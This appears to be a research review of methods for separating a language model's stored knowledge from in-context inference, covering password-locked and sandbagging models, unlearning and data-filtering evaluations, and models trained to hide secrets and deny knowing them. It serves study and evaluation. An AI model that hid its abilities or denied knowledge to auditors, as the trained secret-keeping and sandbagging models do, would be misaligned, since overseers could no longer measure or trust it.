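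To check this, Gao and Gao replaced single sentences in the examples without changing the labels. Using a sentence of the opposite class cut the odds of the right answer about eighteenfold on average, while using a different sentence of the same class hardly changed them. They also found the same components in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, along with some of the flipped-label behaviour that Wei and colleagues had seen only in large models.

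On this account, a prompt with abstract labels teaches the model that "foo" goes with complaints, but the model must already be able to tell a complaint from a compliment. Pan and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that their task learning might partly be an advanced form of recognition. A dozen reviews are hardly enough to teach a model the difference between complaints and compliments, so a high score with "foo" and "bar" is fairly good evidence that the model can judge sentiment.

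Examples can also help a model set aside something it learned. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 16 examples raised a 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 27.2 points on images that contradicted what it had learned in training, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the pattern suggests they learned mostly the answer format. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), even frontier reasoning models didn't fully solve tasks that depend on meanings introduced in the prompt, though they outperformed open-weight models.

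### Other facts as worked examples

The label experiments test skills such as judging sentiment. To test knowledge of facts, an experimenter can choose examples from which the model can't infer the answer. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, built prompts entirely from facts of the same kind as the one they wanted. To ask when Einstein was born, they would write "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let the model continue. The examples show that the answer should be a birth year, but the model can't work out Einstein's from the other two.

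One reason for dropping the question was that its wording can narrow the answer. For facts about positions people held, "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y", perhaps because "elected" fits presidents but not professors.

Wu and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the open-ended test, the model generated a fixed number of tokens, and the answer counted as correct if the right name or date appeared among them. In the multiple-choice test, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of 100 options by multiplying the probabilities of the option's tokens. The fact counted as known if the right option had the highest probability, so random guessing would score 1%. The 99 wrong options were answers to other questions about the same relation, so a birth year was compared only with other birth years.

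| Average of four models on 12 relations | Open-ended | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50 similar facts | 61% | 78% |
| Human-written sentence | 45% | 71% |
| Automatically collected sentence | 32% | 50% |

The lists' lead over human-written sentences shrinks from 16 points to 7 when answer options make the expected type of answer clear under every method. So more than half of the open-ended gain may have come from showing the answer format. The remaining 7 points are better evidence that the lists helped the models identify the relation and retrieve the fact.

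The multiple-choice test still gives a model some hints. An Italian-sounding name makes an Italian answer more likely, and a model can learn from 50 examples which answers are common, as OptiPrompt did from its training facts. The smallest model in a wider comparison, Pythia with 70 million parameters, chose the right option 33.4% of the time. Some of that score probably came from these hints rather than stored facts.

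Birth years provide a clearer test. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates and replaced 40 of them with invented people and dates. The average probability the model assigned to the real dates reached about 0.85, but it assigned almost none to the invented ones. The model therefore could not predict the dates from the list's pattern alone.

The invented people barely affected the model's answers about the laureates around them, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong birth years made its answers much worse. In another test, when a list ended in "Peter Grünberg", Llama2-7B correctly continued with 1939 after four correct examples, but wrote 2007 when most of the years were wrong. When the prompt included the words "was born in", it gave 1939 even after false examples.

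A model can depend on correct examples and still answer from memory. For instance, the model didn't learn Grünberg's birth year from the other laureates. The correct pairs indicated which stored relation to use, and the wrong pairs matched no stored relation. Wu and colleagues take the need for correct examples as a sign of task learning, but sensitivity to wrong labels doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from the examples.

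### Abilities locked behind a password

In most elicitation experiments, nobody knows how much ability the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The score with the password showed how much performance there was for an elicitation method to recover without it.

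They put their demonstrations, which were correct answers to similar problems, into fine-tuning data instead of the prompt, so the model could train on each one many times. In programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution.

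A single solved problem seems too little to teach a model to program, but that needs checking. Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers. This slightly raised the scores on two of the four main tasks, so almost any further training may partly unlock them. The increase was much too small to explain the main result.

The experimenters didn't give the same few demonstrations to a copy of the model that had never had the ability. A rough substitute is Pythia-1B, the weak model for the programming task, which was trained on the strong model's solutions to a tenth of the problems, or roughly 380, and remained weak. That suggests a handful of solutions aren't enough to teach the ability. But Pythia-1B has about a seventh as many parameters as the locked model and may learn more slowly.

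Transfer between subjects is more convincing. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and usually did so even when each area had its own password. Algebra solutions can teach some general mathematical habits, but they are unlikely to teach geometry as well as geometry solutions would, so a model that had never learned geometry should have improved much less.

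*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to prompting and introduced a harder-to-break lock based on circuit-breaking. Training for this lock disrupts the model's activations on the chosen task unless the password is present. Prompting could restore multiple-choice performance under both kinds of lock, but only fine-tuning restored programming ability hidden by circuit-breaking.

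Worked examples in the prompt can fail to elicit an ability that another prompt brings out. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), five examples brought two password-locked Mistral models to 57.8% and 51.4%, but two circuit-broken ones only to 26.8% and 28.1%. Supplying the start of the reply raised one of the circuit-broken models to 60.8%. That model presumably still had the ability, so concluding from its five-example score that it did not would have been a false negative.

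*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the missing comparison. One team prepared two models with hidden abilities and three ordinary ones, and another team tried to tell them apart. Worked examples and other changes to the prompt did not reliably distinguish the two groups. One of the models with hidden abilities improved less than some of the ordinary ones, and even irrelevant text sometimes raised an ordinary model's score.

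Fine-tuning on one demonstration recovered the full hidden performance of both locked models, but it also helped models that had never been locked. One ordinary model gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Llama gained as much on those tasks when it was trained on a single programming transcript instead.

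Noughts and crosses gave the largest gains, with most models rising to nearly 100%. Taylor and colleagues point out that the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from a single demonstration.

The demonstration could also make a locked model's hidden performance look larger than it was. With it, one locked model improved by about 35 points on a set of hacking exercises, although the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points can't have come from removing the lock, so an auditor who counted the whole gain as hidden performance would have overestimated it nearly threefold.

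Subtracting the ordinary models' gains from the locked models' gains wouldn't fully separate teaching from elicitation. Even without a password, an ordinary model may have abilities it doesn't show by default, so its 10-point gain may also be elicitation. Researchers can be sure that a reference model lacks an ability only if they control what it learned in training.

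## Testing whether removed knowledge is still there

A developer can try to keep a model from knowing about a subject through data filtering, which removes documents about the subject before training, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. If the model then answers a question about the subject correctly, the knowledge may have survived. But the question may also have given away the answer, or the model may have learned it during testing.

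Many of these experiments use WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Chance level is 25%.

### Choosing an answer without the question

The choices-only test deletes the question and shows a model only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (*Artifacts or Abduction*, 2024) gave this test to four open models on three benchmarks, with 5 to 25 worked examples that also left out the question. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5% there, 33 points above the baseline.

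HellaSwag may be unusually easy to guess, because people wrote the right continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones. T5, an older and smaller model, reached 72.1% after training on HellaSwag's options alone. On ARC, a set of science questions, the same training left T5 close to the baseline, while the larger models did better. The larger models were probably using something they had learned in their original training, not just patterns in the test.

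Balepur and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They restored the question but made all four options identical, left them blank or removed them, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models barely beat the baseline, so memorised letters are an unlikely explanation. The test would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer.

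Models can also infer a missing question from its answer choices. Balepur and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 to write the missing questions for ARC and then answer them. In a sample of 43 cases where it wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions meant the same as the originals. One original asked about logging companies that don't replant trees, and the model's version asked what happens when demand for lumber is high and trees are scarce. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that reasoning models also do this, and they argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw.

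A model that knows some biology may recognise the only true statement among four answer choices without seeing the question. Success on a choices-only test therefore doesn't mean that a model is ignorant of the subject.

### How much did filtering remove?

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models never had the biology knowledge in question, except for whatever the filter missed, so they are the kind of reference model that the experiments on locked abilities lacked.

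Always choosing the longest option correctly answers 46% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, only about 7 points higher. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer choices without the questions, to find questions that a model could answer by such shortcuts. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the right option on 405 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868.

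They also made a version of the test that never shows the options together. For each question, they calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each possible answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

| Biology questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
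|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 that three models answered from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked without showing the options | 36.3% | about chance | about chance |

The strong filter lowered the score by 13 points on the full set, by 8.5 on the reduced set, and by 24 on the questions thought to be answerable by shortcuts. Many of these shortcut questions must therefore depend on biological knowledge, even if they don't require the particular fact in the question. Filtering out biology should have made little difference if models answered them only by tricks such as choosing the longest option.

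The lead over chance gives more consistent results. The strong filter removed 46% of that lead on the full set, 50% on the shortcut questions and 47% on the rest. Dropping the shortcut questions lowered the filtered model's score but barely changed the estimated share of the lead that filtering removed. The weak filter's effect varied more, from 34% of the lead on the shortcut questions to 51% on the rest.

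The filtered models still scored 34 or 35% on the reduced set, but this isn't good evidence that knowledge survived. Judging by their totals, the three larger models answered 27 to 34% of those 868 questions correctly from the options alone. When O'Brien and colleagues didn't show the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The version without answer options can also miss knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had no such filtering, scored 64.6% on the reduced set and 46.3% without the options. Some of the difference may come from guessing based on the options, but some may come from facts that the model can recognise but not produce. A filtered model with a few weakly stored facts could therefore score at chance.

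Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the reduced set, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

A score may also rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make them false. Training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

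### Putting the information back in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. Those answers show in-context inference, not stored knowledge. They also show that the filtered models could understand the questions, so their low scores elsewhere didn't come from a general inability to answer biology questions.

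Models trained with circuit-breaking to disrupt their activations on the subject often failed even when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. Their low scores without the abstract are therefore weak evidence that they lack the facts, because a model that can't use a fact in its prompt may also be unable to use one in its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models on the subject and supplied the abstract, all the safeguards failed.

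Fine-tuning on the removed subject is a common test of whether knowledge remains, because a model that relearns quickly may never have lost it. But it is hard to decide what counts as quick. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while *DETER* (2026) reports that a model trained without medical documents needed only 0.10 million tokens to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Predicting text depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts, which may explain much of the difference. In any case, fast improvement doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge.

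### Retraining on facts that don't contain the answers

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others, so they don't have to judge how quickly it relearns. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the dates of many twentieth-century events. The experimenter splits the events at random into two groups, retrains the model on the dates in the first group, and asks it for the dates in the second. The first group might include Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975, and the second might include the release of Pac-Man in 1980.

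Knowing when Juan Carlos became king doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out. If the retrained model gives Pac-Man's release date correctly more often than guessing would, the date must already have been in its weights, so unlearning had hidden it without removing it. Retraining on one group of facts can also undo the hiding of the tested facts because the developer used the same unlearning procedure on both groups.

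Deeb and Roger define a fact as completely removed when the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that instead, complete unlearning should leave weights that don't predictably differ from the ones it leaves now. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other knowledge. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not to tell 1948 from 1949.

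They used four datasets and tried to make the facts in each independent:

- The first contains events and their years, with nearby years as the wrong options. For Juan Carlos, these were 1971, 1973 and 1978.
- For MMLU, the test of academic subjects, they grouped the subjects into ten broad categories and kept the retraining and test questions in different categories.
- From WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, they removed those that tested a skill and those that resembled one another, and checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. This left 785 of 3,260 questions.
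- The last pairs invented names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The main model was Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text; gradient difference, which trains the model to predict that text badly while preserving its performance on other text; and training on wrong answers. They applied unlearning to facts written as plain sentences, but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

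The recovery rate is the unlearned model's test score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods when unlearning had done little damage to other abilities.

The recovery rate doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing, so it makes recovery look more complete than it is. If the original model scored 60%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. With guessing at 25%, that is about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing. A model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of about 42% from guessing alone. Even so, most of the knowledge appears to have remained.

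Deeb and Roger also tested the method on knowledge they knew was still stored. They taught Llama 3 invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

### Could retraining teach the answers anyway?

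Questions about independent facts can still share a pattern. For example, if the right option is usually the longest, a model can learn this from the retraining questions and apply it to the test questions. Removing similar questions from WMDP doesn't remove this pattern. Dividing by the retrained original model's score doesn't correct for it either, because the original model already knows many of the answers and has less to gain from the shortcut.

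Retraining a model that never learned the facts would reveal such patterns. Deeb and Roger ran this control with a model that had seen none of the birthdays. Its best test score was 31.2%, slightly above chance and about what one might expect from taking the best of many training settings. They had no comparable model for the facts behind the 88% figure, which were learned in ordinary training.

Recovery was also weakest for the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Those lower rates are close to what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. If so, tests that first teach a model invented facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on ordinary knowledge.

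An earlier version of the dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years, and with that version retraining recovered the birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. It isn't obvious why a few conflicting entries had such a large effect, but the change shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the dataset.

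Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that training on supposedly unrelated facts can raise scores even when a model has no stored facts to recover. They tested Phi-1.5 on questions about fictitious authors who were invented after the model's release. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others. The dataset has ten questions for each of 200 authors, so some of the improvement may come from training on other questions about the same author. Some may also come from learning how the test writers phrased right answers.

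This objection is serious for tests that use those authors, but it applies less to Deeb and Roger's dates, because four nearby years differ little in length or style. The options could still follow a pattern, for instance if the right year usually falls between the wrong ones, but the pattern would have to be strong to explain nearly complete recovery.

A model can also answer correctly by inferring the removed fact from others it still has. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) treats facts as connected, and reports that evaluations that ignore these connections often make current unlearning methods look much more effective than they are. If the developer wants nobody to obtain the answer, such an inference means the removal failed, but it doesn't show that the model still stores the fact itself.

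Another possibility is that retraining only makes the model willing to answer. This would still support Deeb and Roger's conclusion. A willing model that doesn't know when Pac-Man came out will guess the right year about a quarter of the time. If it does much better and the questions contain no usable pattern, it must have stored the information.

Retraining can also restore general ability, which is a more serious problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model so damaged by unlearning that its general accuracy was 26.3%. Retraining raised its score on the supposedly forgotten questions by 16.5 points and its general accuracy to 54.5%. Some of the 16.5-point gain may come from a recovered ability to read questions and eliminate options. This objection applies less to Deeb and Roger's 88% figure, which comes from models with little general damage.

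Two other results suggest that retraining usually teaches models little. In the TRIAGE tests, models that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing from retraining, while models unlearned with the methods that had looked most successful often regained the most. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model unlearned with RMU on five examples from outside the removed material. Its score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five unrelated examples can hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions.

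### Prompts and scoring methods

Feng and colleagues extend their criticism to prompts optimised by a search algorithm. A 100-token string placed before each question can raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. They calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, while encoding the correct answers would take about 1,430, so the string itself might contain the answers.

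The capacity alone doesn't make this likely, because the algorithm used fewer than ten questions to find the string and so had no direct access to the other answers. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama model on the whole test, used seven questions to optimise a string on that copy, and gave the string to the original model. The original's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from the copy, or it may have improved the original's handling of multiple-choice questions. Comparing it with a string optimised without the trained copy would help to distinguish the two explanations.

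Results also depend on the scoring method. With an optimised string, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues scored the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when they scored the answers it wrote out. Retraining also produced a gap. Scores based on letters returned to roughly their original level, but scores based on the text of the answers often didn't, especially for models unlearned by training against the unwanted answers.

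When a model only has to pick an answer letter, a high score could mean that it recognises the right answer but can't produce it, or that it is guessing from the options. These explanations have different implications for whether the knowledge is still stored, so a multiple-choice test should be paired with one that gives no options. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes testing models trained on filtered data with multiple-choice questions, free responses and measures of how well they predict text.

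### Methods designed to survive retraining

Deeb and Roger's test has become standard for new unlearning methods. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, retraining on 80% of the removed facts and testing on the rest. They argue that most methods change the directions along which a model's activations vary most. Many texts share these directions, so retraining on some of the facts restores them for the others too. Their own method concentrates its changes in directions along which activations vary less. The table compares RMU with their combination of techniques that best resisted retraining.

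| Removed facts | Original | RMU, before → after retraining | Newer combination, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The RMU results largely repeat Deeb and Roger's finding. With the newer combination, scores stayed near chance after retraining, while general knowledge, measured on MMLU, barely changed. The low scores also make it less likely that the retraining questions contain a strong shortcut, because these models could have learned it too and scored higher.

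Recovering independent facts through retraining is good evidence that the model still stored them, but failing to recover them is much weaker evidence that they were removed. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts that a method has hidden separately in different parts of the model, because recovering one would not help recover the others. Xiao and colleagues chose to change the directions that retraining has most trouble restoring, which may remove the information or may put it where this test can't reach it.

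Researchers don't agree on how to measure recovery. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) replaces Deeb and Roger's ratio with the difference between the scores before and after retraining. The difference can favour a method that hid less to begin with. On the cybersecurity questions, one of Xiao and colleagues' combinations rose from 31.7% to 43.3%, while another rose from 20.2% to 37.2%. The first rose less but ended higher, and part of the second's increase was only a return to chance from below it. The final score, reported with chance and the original score, is easier to interpret than either the ratio or the difference.

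Other researchers have changed the questions. *RepSelect* (2026) starts from Deeb and Roger's filtered WMDP set and keeps only biology questions with answers under 60 characters, excluding "all of the above" and "none of the above". These filters reduce clues from answer length but leave only 189 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn facts on five topics, retrained it on two of them and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 after 1,000.

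These tests still lack a model that never learned the ordinary facts being tested. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could fill much of that gap for biology. An experimenter could retrain one on Deeb and Roger's first group of questions and test it on the second. Any improvement would show how much the model learns from the questions themselves, and the experimenter could compare it with the improvement in an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model.

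## Models trained to keep a secret, and guessing the secret from their hints

When researchers teach a model a secret themselves, they can use a copy without that training as the reference model that most unlearning tests lacked. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about one secret word without ever saying it, even if the user guessed it.

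The secret word appeared nowhere in the training conversations or the prompts. A model has to infer "gold", for example, after seeing enough hints about wedding rings, Olympic victories and alchemists.

Hints are meant to let the listener guess the secret word, so an experimenter who seems to have found the word inside the model may only have guessed it from the hints.

### Where each secret is

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which much of the same team published in October 2025, describes three kinds of models fine-tuned to use a fact while denying that they know it.

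- The Taboo models play the same game, with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag".
- The User Gender models answer every question as if the user were a woman or, in a second version, a man. When users ask how much iron they need, the female version recommends 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg. Both say they don't know the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model receives an ordinary question followed by an instruction in Base64, such as to reply in the style of a telegram. It follows the instruction but refuses to say what it is.

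In the Taboo and User Gender models, the secret is in the weights. A prompt like "Hint me" contains nothing about a secret word such as "gold". The User Gender secret is an assumption about every user that the model picked up from its training examples, rather than a fact about any particular person.

The Secret Side Constraint model's secret is an instruction in its prompt, written in Base64, a standard encoding that any computer can reverse without a key. About 43,000 training examples taught the model to decode and obey such instructions, and another 5,000 taught it not to reveal them. The weights therefore hold these skills, not the instruction. An experimenter who extracts the instruction has shown that the model decoded it from the prompt, which is in-context inference.

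The October paper lists as a limitation that the base model could already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning. The team chose an auditor that couldn't decode it, because otherwise the auditor could have read the secret from the prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reused all three kinds of model in *Activation Oracles* and wrote that "None of these secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone." That is true of Taboo and User Gender, but for Secret Side Constraint it is true only if the reader can't decode Base64. Karvonen and colleagues themselves note that this model gets its secret from the prompt.

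### Checking that the models learned their secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* checked that its models had the secrets before trying to elicit them. Each Taboo model had to think of any word and hint at it, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 how clearly the hint pointed to the secret word. The User Gender models answered 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The Secret Side Constraint model had to follow encoded instructions that it hadn't seen in training.

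The base models, which had no secret, provided a lower bound. For an upper bound, the team put the secret in the base models' prompts by naming the word, stating the user's gender or leaving the instruction unencoded. The base models scored at or near chance without the secret, and the fine-tuned models scored about as well as base models that had been told the secret.

This is most of a two-by-two comparison, with the secret itself as the cue. For User Gender, the base model's result also shows that the questions don't give away the answer. The Secret Side Constraint result is harder to interpret. A model may be able to decode a string without treating it as an instruction to follow, so a low obedience score doesn't show that the base model couldn't read it.

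### Guessing from the hints alone

In the earlier Taboo study, Cywiński and colleagues gave the hints to a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, and asked it to guess the word. It made ten guesses per Taboo model, each based on a different reply, and got at least one right for 95% of the models. About 55% of its individual guesses were correct.

They also tried two methods for reading the word from the Taboo models' activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Each method found the word at least once in ten tries for 35% of the models. Allowing five candidates per try raised this to 75% for the logit lens and 55% for the autoencoder, but left the experimenter with up to 50 candidates for each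 secret.

Cywiński and colleagues take the guesser's success as a sign that the hints were good and the task fairly simple, and they doubt that the approach would work on a model hiding an objective.

A correct guess is still evidence of stored knowledge, because a copy of Gemma that wasn't trained on the secret would hint at the same word only by chance. But it doesn't show that finding the word required looking inside the model.

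The internal readings may also have depended on the hints. Cywiński and colleagues averaged the readings over the model's whole reply, so they included activations from the model processing its own description of the word. Any competent model that reads a good description of a smile will probably represent the idea of smiling. Running the same hints through Gemma without the secret-keeping training would have shown how much of the 35% came from the description.

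Another result from Cywiński and colleagues has the same problem. When they began a sentence revealing the secret and let the model finish it, 15% of the models gave the word in at least one of ten tries. After three turns of the game, 70% did. They describe the earlier turns as a warm-up, but those turns also filled the conversation with hints, and a model with no secret might have guessed the word from them.

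### The same readings from an untrained copy

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* adds the missing control. In some trials, the auditor, a small model, received the prompt, the reply, and readings from the secret-keeping model's activations, presented as lists of words or short descriptions. In others, the readings came from the base model.

The table shows results for ordinary prompts, using the type of reading that worked best for each secret. For Taboo and User Gender, the figures are the share of correct guesses. For Secret Side Constraint, they are GPT-4's ratings, out of 100, of how close the best of five guesses came to the instruction.

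| What the auditor saw | Taboo | User Gender | Secret Side Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42% | 52% | 24 |
| Conversation and secret-keeping model's readings | 85% | 85% | 49 |
| Conversation and base model's readings | 30% | 50% | 27 |

The Taboo readings came from the point just before the reply began, when the model hadn't written any hints. Neither the hints nor a prompt as uninformative as "Hint me" can explain what was in those activations. Readings from the base model at the same point lowered the auditor's score, presumably by distracting it with irrelevant words. The 43-point gain must therefore come from changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

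The 85% reflects more than the readings. The auditor also got a hint and 100 candidate words, so it could search the list for a word that fitted the hint. Activations narrowed the choice, and inference from the hint probably narrowed it much further.

User Gender is the clearest of the three results. The team chose prompts for which the user's gender was rarely relevant, such as how to improve posture at a desk, and an auditor that saw only the conversation did little better than chance. Nearly all of the gain to 85% came from the readings, and the base model's readings gave no gain.

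For Secret Side Constraint, the base model's readings raised the score slightly, from 24 to 27, which the team attributes to the model's existing ability to decode Base64. The fine-tuned model's readings helped much more. It may have decoded the strings better or paid more attention to them, but under either explanation the instruction came from the prompt.

### Direct questions and unfinished replies

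The team also tried demanding the secret outright. The models usually refused, and their refusals contained no hints. The next table again shows results for the best method of each type. In the completion-based methods, the experimenters begin the model's reply, or the user's next message, and let the model finish it.

| Direct questions | Taboo | User Gender | Secret Side Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
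| Conversation only | 1% | 50% | 13 |
| With internal readings | 4% | 87% | 52 |
| With a completion-based method | 7% | 98% | 97 |

Completion-based methods passed 90% on two of the three secrets, but the two scores mean different things. The User Gender score is an average over the female and male versions, so a model that always finished the sentence with "female" would score 50%. The 98% score is therefore strong evidence that each version had stored its own answer.

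The Secret Side Constraint score shows that the model could decode text in its context and could be made to say what it had decoded. An experimenter would need to test Llama 3.3 70B on the same strings without the fine-tuning before crediting fine-tuning with this result, because the original model might also decode them well when asked.

Completion-based methods hardly worked on the Taboo models, even though the models had learned their secret words well enough to give good hints. According to the paper, training had specifically suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language notably improved success.

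Internal readings failed for a different reason. A model can refuse to answer without representing its secret word in its activations, which leaves little for a reading to detect. The auditor's best score with readings fell from 85% on requests for hints to 4% on direct questions, even though the models' weights were the same. A failed reading is therefore poor evidence that the weights lack the secret.

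The comparison doesn't show how much of that fall was due to losing the hints, because when the prompt demands the word instead of requesting a hint, the model also no longer needs to recall the word to respond.

### Training data that made the secret too easy to find

Internal readings looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the October paper. The Taboo and User Gender models in that draft were trained only on conversations connected with their secrets. In a footnote to the revised version, the team explains that this biased the models' activation patterns towards the secrets, which made readings "unrealistically effective" for Taboo.

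If every training conversation is about gold, a model can do well by favouring the word "gold" whatever the user says. An experimenter may then find "gold" in almost any of its activations. To prevent this, the team added ten times as much unrelated chat from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Favouring "gold" doesn't help a model with that chat, so training is more likely to teach it to represent the word only when someone is playing the game. The revised results, in which no method of reading the models' internals scored above 4% on direct Taboo questions, come from models trained this way.

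The earlier readings were correct, because the word had still come from the weights. But they were poor evidence of how well the methods would work on a secret that a model had learned during ordinary training, as one topic among many.

Fine-tuned models can also carry traces that point towards a secret without containing it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's next-word predictions before and after fine-tuning to see which words became more likely. For a Taboo model hiding "smile", these included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Someone still has to infer "smile" from that list, and "camera" might seem just as good a guess. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which reuses the 20 Taboo words, also requires this inference. It gives a small language model labels describing the activations and asks it to name one word.

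### Activation oracles on the same models

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on varied tasks to answer arbitrary questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle activations from the direct questions and asked it for the secret. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. On Secret Side Constraint it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On User Gender it was right 97% of the time, about as often as the best completion-based method.

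The Taboo result is good evidence that the oracle found the word in the activations. The prompts contained no hints, and each of the 20 models had a different word. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be right for one model in 20, or 5%.

The comparison with 4% is less reliable. The 4% figure comes from the October paper and is an average over three words rather than 20. That paper's auditor was a 4-billion-parameter model choosing from a long list, while the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Some of the difference may come from the different words or the different models guessing them.

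An oracle's score also depends heavily on which activations it is given. In a Taboo test by Karvonen and colleagues, an oracle with less varied training scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with only the activation from the point where the reply begins. An auditor who didn't know the secret could not easily find out which position to use.

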